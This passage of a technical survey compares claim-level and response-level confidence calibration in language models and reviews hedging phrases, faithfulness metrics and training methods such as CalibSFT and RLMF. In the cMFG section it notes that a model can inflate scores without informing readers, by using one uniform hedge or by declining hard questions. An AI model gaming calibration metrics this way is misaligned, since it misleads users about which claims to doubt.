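During reinforcement learning with three such methods, ECE fell from about 24–26 points to 8–14, while AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Eight attempts at the same question produced fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average. After training with one of these methods, the model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. On the held-out tests, however, AUROC improved on average.

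Their remedy, CalibSFT, is ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target score halfway between the question's success rate and 1 if the answer is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. It selects equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model trains on low scores as often as high ones, and it trains the reasoning only on correct answers. With the same method as in the two-test comparison, CalibSFT lowered average ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other questions.

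Wang and colleagues tested mathematics and short-answer reasoning questions with one score per answer, not long prose. CURE's failed joint training is evidence that the same collapse happens when a model scores the claims in a long answer. It also suggests that a better starting point may not prevent the collapse, because Liu and Wang had already fine-tuned that model on corrected confidences. LoVeC trained text and scores together without an obvious collapse, possibly because its reward for accuracy is so small that the proportion of true sentences barely changed and giving high scores remained risky.

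### Sentence tags or claim tags

Scoring each sentence leaves the prose as it is and doesn't require a tool to split it into claims. But one sentence can contain both true and false claims, as many did in FActScore's biographies. The chemist's first sentence has the right birthplace and university but the wrong year. LoVeC's grader gives partly correct sentences ratings in the middle of its scale, so it might give this one a 6, and a perfectly trained model would then write 6 after the sentence. A reader could take that as a 60% chance that the sentence is true, when one detail is false, and the score doesn't show which one. With separate scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on the three claims, the reader would know to check the year.

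Claim scores also have drawbacks. The model has to write out its reasoning and a list of claims before the answer, then turn the list into prose without changing its content. Letting the model define its own claims also gives it another way to avoid being wrong, which is to make them vague. Before the second part of its format training, CURE's model produced the claim that the fastest heavy metal song is likely to come from a well-known band such as Slayer, with confidence 0.7. Liu and Wang added that second part, which trains the model to write checkable and faithful claims, to reduce such output.

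Some text doesn't divide into independent claims. In a mathematical solution, for example, removing one step can break the rest, so Wu and colleagues kept solutions whole and trained a small model to flag the doubtful steps. They had no correctness labels for single steps, so they trained it on whether the final answer was right. They measured the benefit as the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong output improves when the model can withhold or flag output it has low confidence in. The gain was 0.806 for whole solutions but only 0.183 for single steps, though this was still higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.019 on steps.

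Neither the LoVeC paper nor the CURE paper compares sentence scores with claim scores on the same answers. For text with one fact per sentence, the choice hardly matters, and sentence scores require less text. For dense biographies, claim scores seem worth the extra text if someone checks the claims for vagueness as well as truth.

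## Claim-level and response-level calibration compared

Readers can use claim-level confidence scores to decide which claim to check. Decisions about the whole answer, such as whether to send it to a customer or pass the question to a stronger model, require one confidence score per answer, and the user has to decide what that score should match.

### Three targets for a whole answer

The strictest target is binary and requires every claim to be correct. A second target is the share of claims that are correct. A third is a graded quality score, such as a mark from 0 to 5, which can also reflect relevance, completeness and clarity. The chemist's biography has five claims with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the third and fifth are false.

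| Target | Confidence from the claims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim correct | 0.156 if errors are independent | no |
| Share of claims correct | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Graded quality | not determined by the claims | say, 3 out of 5 |

The first row multiplies the five confidences and the second averages them. The 0.12 gap in the second row is only weak evidence of overconfidence because, if errors are independent, the share of true claims in such a biography has a standard deviation of 0.18 around 0.72 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

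The first target gets harder to meet as answers get longer. Twenty claims that are each 95% likely to be true, with independent errors, are all true only 36% of the time. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses this target for answers after a program has removed doubtful claims. An empty answer automatically meets the target, so the paper also reports how many of the supported claims remain.

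### Errors that come together

Suppose two claims each have a well-calibrated confidence of 0.8, so each is wrong 20% of the time. If they are never wrong together, one or the other is wrong 40% of the time, and both are right with probability 0.6. If they are always wrong together, both are right with probability 0.8. Independence gives 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For any number of claims,

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-c_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all correct}) \;\le\; \min_i c_i .$$

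The chemist's five confidences therefore allow anything from 0 to 0.4, and 0.156 is the value for one special case.

Errors tend to occur together for at least two reasons. One mistake can lead to another, as when a model gets a person's profession wrong and invents a career to match. Questions also differ in difficulty. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that when programs check a model's answers, pooling easy and hard questions makes their errors look correlated even if they are independent within each question. The same applies to claims. If every claim is right on half the questions and 60% are right on the other half, the average is 0.8, but two claims about the same question are both right with probability (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, not 0.8² = 0.64. A model that gave confidences of 1.0 on the first half and 0.6 on the second, instead of 0.8 throughout,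 could safely multiply the confidences of claims about the same question here. So part of the dependence disappears if the confidence reflects how hard the question is.

The expected share of correct claims in an answer is the mean of the claims' true probabilities, whether or not the claims are dependent. Dependence changes how much that share varies between answers. If errors cluster, some answers are almost entirely correct and others almost entirely wrong. Rahali and colleagues avoid assuming independence by setting their cutoff from whole graded answers instead of single claims.

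### Calibrated at one level but not the other

A model can be calibrated on whole answers but not on individual claims, or the reverse. The table shows two hypothetical models whose answers each contain ten claims.

| Model | Answers | Confidences | Claims true | Mean confidence | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | five at 0.9, five at 0.5 | 3 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | half | five at 0.8, five at 0.6 | 4 and 5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
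| 2 | other half | ten at 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Model 1 has a response-level ECE of 0, because its mean confidence equals the share of true claims in every answer. But claims it gives 0.9 confidence are right 60% of the time and claims it gives 0.5 are right 80% of the time, so its claim-level ECE is 0.30. Its AUROC over claims is 0.38, so a reader who trusted the high scores would do worse than someone guessing.

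Model 2's claims are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of its claims at 0.8 confidence are true and 60% of those at 0.6 are true. Its response-level ECE is 0.20 because the claims at 0.6 are all true in answers to one kind of question and mostly false in answers to the other, yet the model gives them the same confidence in both.

### Weighting by claim or by answer

Claim-level ECE usually pools all the claims, so an answer with 30 claims counts six times as much as one with five. Response-level ECE counts every answer equally. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to every claim, and 27 of 30 claims are true in a long answer but only 2 of 5 in a short one. When the claims are pooled, 83% are true and the model looks slightly underconfident. Averaging the accuracy of the two answers gives 65%, which makes the model look overconfident by 15 points. Weighting by claim suits a tool that flags individual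 claims, while weighting by answer suits a person who reads one answer at a time.

Pooling claims also makes a test look larger than it is. If 1,000 claims come from 40 answers of 25 claims each, and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 claims provide about as much information as 172 independent claims.

A claim-level or response-level average can hide a group of questions on which the model does badly. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested standard methods for calibrating claims and for giving statistical guarantees about whole outputs. Both worked well over the full dataset but poorly in some subgroups. Methods that used subgroup information improved the results there without losing the overall guarantee.

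### Ranking within one answer and across answers

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten have a score of 1. One response to the second is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. If the responses were claims and the questions were biographies, an editor could use the score to identify the less reliable biography, but not to find the false claims within either one.

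The paper addresses this by computing AUROC for each question and then averaging, leaving out questions whose responses are all right or all wrong. Applied to claims, this method would exclude every answer without an error. The within-answer AUROC of a very accurate model would then be based only on its flawed answers, which might be few.

Ranking whole answers is useful in itself. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* asked three small models the same questions and kept the answer with the highest response-level confidence. The share of true claims in biographies was 55.6%, compared with 50.2% for the best single model and 48.4% when answers were chosen by semantic entropy instead.

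### Confidence as a distribution over grades

For the third target, Huang and colleagues replace the single confidence with a distribution over grades. A model might be 20% confident that the chemist's biography deserves 3 out of 5, 50% confident in a 4 and 30% confident in a 5. The expected grade is 4.1, or 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues get the distribution in two ways. In self-grading, the model grades its own answer many times, and the frequency of each grade becomes its probability. In the other method, the model writes several more answers, and the similarity of each one to the original counts as one vote for a grade.

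The correct grade is also a distribution, since graders may disagree. To measure calibration, Huang and colleagues compute a separate ECE for each grade $s$. Of the answers to which the model gives a 50% chance of a 4, half should get a 4. They then weight the results by how often each grade occurs:

$$\mathrm{ECE\text{-}M} = \sum_s \Pr(\text{grade} = s)\,\mathrm{ECE}_s .$$

This treats a 3 and a 0 as equally wrong when the right grade is 4, so they also report the correlation between expected and actual grades. They tested five models, from Llama 2 13B to GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4 graded the answers for three of the four tasks. The table gives averages over the models, in percent, for ASQA (a set of ambiguous factual questions) and for summaries of news articles.

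| Signal | ECE-M, ASQA | Correlation, ASQA | ECE-M, summaries | Correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence likelihood | 28.2 | 0.7 | 77.2 | −7.5 |
| Self-grading | 29.0 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| Similarity to other answers | 18.3 | 46.8 | 64.5 | 15.5 |

Similarity worked best on ASQA, where two answers can agree or disagree about facts. Self-grading had the lowest ECE-M on summaries. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement is harder to measure in open-ended text.

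Sentence likelihood puts nearly all its probability on the lowest grade, which is useless, yet it scores slightly better than self-grading on ASQA under ECE-M. This happens because ECE-M weights the error for each grade by how often that grade occurs. If no answer deserves the lowest grade, the method's worst error gets a weight of zero, and the ECE for each other grade equals that grade's frequency. With grades split 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the total is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30 points. If 88% of answers get the same grade, it is about 78 points. The score then depends on how the grades are spread and hardly at all on the model, which probably accounts for both the 28.2 and the 77.2.

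More capable models were not better calibrated. On ASQA, GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest average grade, 72.6, but a correlation of only 30.5. Vicuna 13B had the lowest grade, 50.8, and the highest correlation, 58.2.

### Fact-level scores that average within each answer

In *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues propose a framework that gives each claim a confidence, a correctness score and a relevance score. Their error measure, F-ECE, first computes two averages for each answer $i$ with $M_i$ claims:

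$$\mathrm{corr}_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_j \mathrm{corr}_i^j \times \mathrm{rel}_i^j, \qquad \mathrm{conf}_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_j \mathrm{conf}_i^j .$$

It then sorts the answers into bins and compares the two. Despite its name, F-ECE is therefore a response-level measure built from claim scores. If all its claims were relevant, Model 1 in the earlier table would get a perfect F-ECE of 0 even though its claims are off by 0.30.

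A claim's relevance affects the target but not the confidence. If a grader gives the chemist's birthplace a relevance of 0.5 and the other claims 1, the target for the biography falls from 0.60 to 0.50, while the mean confidence stays at 0.72. The confidence methods in the experiments estimate whether a claim is true or recurs in other samples, not whether it is relevant. A model whose confidence perfectly matched the truth of each claim would therefore look overconfident whenever it added a true but marginal detail.

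Yuan and colleagues tested five models on ASQA and LongFact and concluded that fact-level calibration is a stricter standard than response-level calibration, which they measured using one confidence for the whole answer. Their figures give this conclusion limited support. For stated confidence and for agreement between samples, fact-level error was lower than response-level error in 13 of 20 comparisons, including nine of the ten on ASQA. They base their conclusion more on differences between models, which were wider at the fact level on LongFact.

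They also found that models' confidence in whole answers had much the same distribution as the highest confidence among the claims in each answer. A model that behaved this way on the chemist's biography would report about 0.9 for the whole answer, although the mean confidence of its claims is 0.72 and the chance that all are right is at most 0.4. They compared distributions over many answers, so the finding doesn't prove that the most confident claim sets the score in any one answer. It is still a good reason to compute the response-level score from the claims instead of asking the model for it.

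### How much of the gap comes from averaging

*Atomic Calibration* has the largest comparison of the two levels, covering seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families and three question sets: questions about 500 people, the 1,140 LongFact questions, and the WildHallucinations topics. The researchers report that calibration error was consistently higher at the claim level than at the response level, and conclude that models that look well calibrated at the response level do poorly at the claim level.

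However, their response-level confidence is the average of the claim confidences, and the response-level outcome is the share of claims that are true. Both levels use the same numbers, so the difference between them must come from how those numbers are combined, because errors cancel and every answer gets equal weight. The table averages the published ECEs, in points, over the three question sets and the smallest model of each family.

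| Confidence method | Claim-level | Response-level |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 samples that support the claim | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| The same, ignoring samples that don't mention it | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| P(True), claim alone | 22.8 | 12.8 |
| P(True), with context | 19.8 | 10.0 |
| Numeric rating | 18.1 | 16.6 |

Response-level ECE was lower in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Averaging removed between 43% and 50% of the error for support counts and both versions of P(True), but very little for the other two methods. Averaging cancels errors only if some claims have too much confidence and others too little. If nearly all claims have too much, the average does too, which is probably what happened with these two methods on biographies. A large drop from claim-level to response-level ECE is therefore a sign that the claim scores are wrong in both directions, which a response-level test can't detect.

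The Brier scores differ even more, but the comparison is misleading because most of the gap would appear even with a perfectly calibrated model. On biographies from Llama 3 8B, support counts had a Brier score of 17.8 by claim and 3.3 by answer (both multiplied by 100). A claim is either true or false, so 70% confidence in a claim that is 70% likely to be true has an expected squared error of 0.21. If an answer contains 25 such claims and they are independent, predicting that 70% of them are true has an expected squared error of only 0.21/25, or about 0.008.

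Response-level calibration also loses its advantage when the model judges the whole answer directly. On biographies, P(True) for the whole answer had an ECE of about 45 points for each of the three small models, compared with 29 to 33 points when the model judged claims one at a time.

Calibration can also look worse on larger units. Bouchard and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in single claims and in whole sentences from biographies. The ECE was 9 to 23 points for claims and 28 to 48 for sentences, and every model's ECE was at least twice as high for sentences. This is probably because a sentence with three facts is more likely to contain an error than any one of the facts, and models don't lower their confidence enough to account for this. Whether a larger unit helps or hurts calibration depends on whether the target is the average accuracy of its claims or requires all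 of them to be right. For ranking, Amit and colleagues found that confidence worked better on coarser units than on single items.

### Model size and position in the answer

In *Atomic Calibration*, the claim-level ECE of support counts was between 6 and 14 points for all seven models and differed little between small and large ones. The ECE of numeric ratings on biographies fell with model size, from 26.8 to 10.6 points for Llama 3 and from 41.5 to 11.4 for Qwen2. It did not fall with size on LongFact, where the largest Qwen2 model had an ECE of 6.1 points and the smallest had 3.5.

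The researchers also divided each answer into five consecutive parts. When the models judged their own claims, average confidence fell through the answer. With the sampling methods, it was lowest in the middle. The researchers suggest that answers open and close with general remarks, such as that a person is famous, which recur in most samples, while the middle holds details that vary from sample to sample. This is another instance of the omission problem with resampling. These changes in confidence hurt calibration only if accuracy doesn't change to match. Accuracy probably does change somewhat, because early mistakes affect what follows.

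Different confidence methods also agreed more on whole answers than on individual claims. This would be expected if they all distinguish familiar topics from obscure ones but assess the details differently.

### Claim scoring against simple rescaling

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested whether splitting an answer into claims improves calibration enough to justify the extra computation. Their method extracts claims with GPT-4o-mini, scores each one by a mixture of sample support and the model's own confidence, then recalibrates the scores. It needs about six model calls per question. To get one score for the whole answer, they take the mean or the minimum of the claim scores. The mean estimates the share of claims that are true, while the minimum is an upper bound on the probability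 that all of them are true.

The alternative that needs less compute takes the likelihood of the answer, adjusted for length, and rescales it with one fitted number (temperature scaling) or two (Platt scaling). The table gives the ECE, in points, for the four models that have both kinds of result. TriviaQA has ordinary trivia questions, and TruthfulQA has questions built around misconceptions and false premises.

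| Model | TriviaQA, unscaled | TriviaQA, temperature | TriviaQA, Platt | TriviaQA, claims | TruthfulQA, temperature | TruthfulQA, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 5.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 9.6 | 23.2 | 0.6 | 11.8 | 41.2 |

Abbasli and colleagues conclude that claim scoring with recalibration reduces ECE on factual questions. On TriviaQA, however, temperature scaling gave lower ECE than claim scoring for three of the four models, and so did the unscaled likelihood for Llama and Mistral. Claim scoring had clearly lower ECE only on GPT-4o, where it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC there was 0.623, against 0.765 for the likelihood, and its Brier score was also worse, at 0.208 against 0.163.

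On TruthfulQA, claim scoring did worse than temperature scaling on all four models. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to consensus failure, in which a model fluently repeats a false claim and the method passes on its mistaken confidence. They recommend adding a step that looks for contradictions or retrieves evidence. Their explanation fits the design of TruthfulQA, but their results for GPT-4o count against it. Under claim scoring, the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over confidence thresholds from strict to none, was 0.002. Yet the AUROC was 0.370, which means that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Both can be true only if almost no answers were marked wrong. The ECE of 41 points then comes from too little confidence in answers marked correct, whereas a consensus failure produces too much confidence in false ones.

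Neither dataset tests long answers. The extractor found three to five claims per response on TriviaQA and four to six on TruthfulQA, compared with about 25 in a typical biography. Abbasli and colleagues expect the largest benefit on long answers that mix true and false claims, but they did not test this.

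## What hedging words convey and whether they match the model's confidence

A model can also express doubt in words, as in "she probably received her doctorate in 1958". A researcher has to assign a number to "probably" before scoring that sentence with ECE, Brier or AUROC.

### From a phrase to a number

The most direct way to measure what a hedging phrase conveys is to ask people what probability they take it to mean. A survey by Flanagan and Fagen-Ulmschneider, which many later papers use, has answers from more than 120 people on 18 phrases, including "almost certain" and "about even". Survey results can then be used to make a table that matches phrases to probabilities. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) based their table in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* on a 2022 meta-analysis of such studies.

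| Phrase | Confidence |
|---|---|
| impossible | 0 to 0.10 |
| almost impossible | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| unlikely | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| somewhat doubtful | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| possible | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| likely | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| quite likely | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| very likely | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| certain | 0.90 to 1 |

With this table, the five confidences in the chemist's biography (0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4) become "very likely", "quite likely", "likely", "very likely" and "somewhat doubtful". The last row is generous because a claim with confidence 0.91 counts as certain, although about one in eleven such claims should be false.

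Tables that map hedging phrases to probabilities have no entry for "if memory serves" or "I'm under the impression that". Many researchers therefore ask a language model to read the whole sentence and estimate how probable the writer considers the statement. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Llama 4 Maverick this way and calls it reliable because it gave higher probabilities to phrases such as "almost certain" than to phrases such as "unlikely". Ranking phrases correctly is enough for AUROC, but ECE requires accurate probabilities. A judge that reads "probably" as 0.95 and "possibly" as 0.85 ranks them correctly but would make most hedged text look overconfident.

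A judge may also know whether the statement is true, and this can affect how it reads the hedge. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models what another person's hedged statement implied about that person's certainty. Seven gave numbers close to those people give, but the models' numbers depended far more than people's on whether the statement was true. If a judge gives "probably" a lower number whenever it recognises the statement as false, the hedges will seem to separate true claims from false ones, when the separation actually comes from the judge.

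### The benchmark of human ratings

The third way is to train a small model on human ratings. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, ranging from high confidence to refusing to answer. Paid workers then rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, with five workers rating each sentence.

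Some workers gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer, though the instructions called for 0. Tao and colleagues therefore identified the workers who rated refusals correctly, computed the mean and standard deviation of their ratings at each level, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings and used the average rating as the correct answer.

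Their mapper, a small text classifier trained on human ratings of other sentences, had a mean squared error of 51 on this benchmark, or a typical error of about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5's typical error was about 14 points with a simple prompt and 17 with a more elaborate one from earlier work. The mapper costs almost nothing to run, while GPT-5 with the elaborate prompt cost about $3 for one pass over a standard question set. But the accuracy comparison is biased toward the mapper. Its training ratings had passed through the same filter as the test ratings, so it could learn where the filter's bands lay.

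### One phrase, many readers

The filter removed three quarters of the ratings. If all the workers had read the sentences as the reference group did, and ratings were roughly bell-shaped, its band of one standard deviation on each side would have kept about two thirds. Some of the difference must come from careless workers, but some probably comes from people reading the same words differently. The benchmark can't separate the two, and it keeps only the sentences on which enough raters agreed.

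Tao and colleagues acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" can reasonably be read as either 30% or 70% confidence. Suppose half of all readers take it as 30% and half as 70%, and that claims a model introduces with "I believe" are true half the time. Scored on the average reading of 50%, the model has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. But half of the readers are 20 points too low and half are 20 points too high, and the Brier score under either reading is 0.29. Tao and colleagues suggest treating a hedge as a distribution over probabilities instead. They note that earlier work did this for 16 terms, but that it would be hard to do for free-form hedges.

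### Matching the truth and matching the model

A hedge that has been assigned a number is calibrated if the number matches how often claims hedged that way are true, and faithful if it matches the model's own confidence, which researchers usually estimate by resampling. The table shows two invented models, each of which is calibrated or faithful but not both.

| | Model that repeats misconceptions | Model that always writes "likely" |
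|---|---|---|
| Confidence its words convey | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Its own confidence, from resampling | 1.0 | 1.0 on half the claims, 0.4 on the rest |
| Share of claims that are true | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Gap between words and truth | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gap between words and own confidence | 0 | 0.3 |

The first model writes "certainly" because it gives the same answer every time, so its wording is faithful to its consistency, but it is badly overconfident. The second model is calibrated, but its wording doesn't show which answers it would change if asked again.

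For any group of claims, the gap between the average confidence the wording conveys and the share of claims that are true is at most the average gap between the conveyed confidence and the model's confidence, plus the gap between the model's average confidence and the share that are true. So if a model's confidence is calibrated and its hedges match that confidence, the hedges are calibrated too. Training hedges to match the model's confidence also takes less work than training them to match the truth, because no one has to grade the answers.

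Tao and colleagues used their mapper to compare models' hedging with the correctness of their answers to short factual questions. On SimpleQA, a difficult set, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 54 points and an AUROC of 0.62 when asked only the question. When the prompt told it to hedge if uncertain, its ECE fell to 20 points and its AUROC rose to 0.82. GPT-5 hardly changed, with an ECE of 47 points either way and an AUROC close to 0.5. The ECE excludes refusals but the AUROC counts them as zero confidence, so a model can raise its AUROC by declining hard questions as well as by hedging.

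They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for faithfulness, training it to hedge according to how much its own sampled answers varied. On another question set, NQ-Open, this made the hedges match correctness better. ECE fell from 44 to 28 points and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, ECE fell only from 78 to 76 points. The sampled confidence that the model was learning to imitate had an ECE of 49 points there, so faithful hedges couldn't have been well calibrated.

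### A score for faithful hedging

The standard measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. They define the decisiveness of a claim, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$, as the probability that a reader would give it judging only from the text. For an answer with claims $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|,$$

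where $\mathrm{conf}(A)$ is 1 minus the share of 20 sampled answers that contradict the claim. If the chemist's biography states all five claims flatly, decisiveness is 1 throughout, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, and faithfulness is 0.72. With the hedges from the table above, each read as the middle of its range, it is about 0.96.

The flat version's score of 0.72 is the mean confidence, so a model that is usually confident can score well without ever hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and give every bin equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on this metric, which they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

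They say a model that hedges at random also scores 0.5, but that depends on what "random" means. The scores below assume that the model's confidence levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Way of hedging | cMFG |
|---|---|
| never | 0.50 |
| a random level between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| "about even" on every claim | 0.75 |
| exactly matching confidence | 1.00 |

A model can thus raise its cMFG from 0.5 to 0.75 with one phrase that doesn't help readers see which claims to doubt. ECE has the same weakness, since a model can get a low ECE by always stating the same confidence. A similar remedy for cMFG is to also report whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

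Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of questions with one-sentence answers. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Prompts that asked for hedging raised cMFG to at most 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, still below the score for "about even". In the best cases they plotted, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, so the models often hedged answers they were sure of and stated doubtful ones without hedging.

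### What prompts achieve

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten datasets covering factual questions, mathematics, science and common sense. When models were not asked to hedge, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of five prompts for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Choosing the prompts by their results inflates these scores, but they are still below 0.75.

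They tested the judges by inserting phrases from the human survey into 300 short answers and comparing each judge's scores with people's average ratings. The judge they chose, Gemini 2.0 Flash with a new prompt, had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the human averages. The scoring method from Yona and colleagues reached only 0.06, although Yona and colleagues had reported general agreement with the same survey. The finding that models don't hedge by default still holds, because a sentence with no hedge is easy to recognise. Findings about how well hedges match confidence when models are prompted to hedge are less secure.

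Liu, Yona and colleagues also applied methods for calibrating confidence against the truth. Two of these cut cMFG sharply. One of the two, SAR, lowered it from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17. They conclude that calibrating against the truth can harm faithfulness. But if all ten bins contain answers, cMFG can't fall below 0.2, because a claim with confidence 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the confidence its wording conveys. SAR's confidences must have covered only part of the range, so the drop may be due more to the scale of its scores than to the hedges. Temperature scaling, which doesn't change the scale, raised cMFG in eight of 16 cases and lowered it in five.

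MetaFaith has one model write a system prompt that tells another to reflect on its confidence and express it. The paper reports improvements of up to 61% across 14 models, and 83% of the time people preferred the results to those of a plain request to hedge.

A model might still use hedging words consistently, even if they don't convey what they would from a person. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was fairly sure, for example, a user who knew this could interpret the word correctly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this idea with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The study averaged a model's sampled confidence over all the sentences in which it used a given phrase. If a model wrote "I think" in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the phrase's average would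 be 0.8.

They then used these values to predict confidence in new sentences. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one, so a phrase's meaning shifts with the subject. The values also differed little between phrases, with a standard deviation of 8% to 29% of their mean. They varied least for the two Gemini 3 models, which also had the smallest errors within a dataset. Confidence is easy to predict if it is nearly the same whatever the phrase, so that accuracy is less impressive than it looks.

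Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Liu and Cohan removed sentences without a hedge from the ranking, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39. These two models apparently distinguish hedging from not hedging much better than they distinguish one hedge from another. A MetaFaith-style prompt made the phrases' values more alike in all four models they tested. This is consistent with such prompts raising cMFG partly by making models hedge more, with little improvement in choosing what to hedge.

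### Training models to hedge

Eikema and colleagues train the hedges in directly, with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA.
2. Give each answer a confidence, which is 1 minus the share of the other nine that contradict it.
3. Look up the matching phrase in the table, and either work it into the sentence or append it.
4. Fine-tune the model on the results.

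This process does not check whether an answer is true. It is meant to change only how the model words its answers. On PopQA, cMFG rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 for three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters when the hedging phrase was part of the sentence. The largest model scored about the same on two other question sets, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The hedges can read oddly. For example, when asked who directed a certain film, one model gave Bryan Elsley as its answer by saying it was unlikely that he directed it.

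Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model with GRPO to write a numeric confidence score after each sentence, as LoVeC does, but the main reward is for matching the model's own sampled confidence. Smaller rewards cover accuracy, calibration against the truth and format. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the scores as hedges suited to the reader.

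The new element, which they call RLMF, is that the model also predicts what share of its scores are faithful. If it predicts $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the true share is $F_{\text{gold}}$, then

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2,$$

and GRPO multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by $1 + Z$ for answers that are more faithful than average. A model that predicts 0.9 when the share is 0.4 gets a factor of 1.75, and an exact prediction gets 2.

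They trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on the same ten datasets as *MetaFaith*. The table gives averages for two of their models. The cMFG score is a revised version meant to depend less on how a model's confidences are spread. The Brier score compares sampled confidence with whether the answers are correct.

| Method | Faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Brier | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Brier |
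|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning without $Z$ | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| RLMF, numeric scores | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

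These are the strongest results so far. On PopQA, the scores also tracked sampled confidence at every level, which wouldn't happen if the model always hedged the same way. The largest gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, 63%, comes from Qwen3-8B, where that baseline did worse than the untrained model. For Llama the gain was 9%, and the Brier score got worse. The untrained Llama's scores on all ten datasets are identical to those *MetaFaith* published under the original cMFG, so its row may not be comparable with the others.

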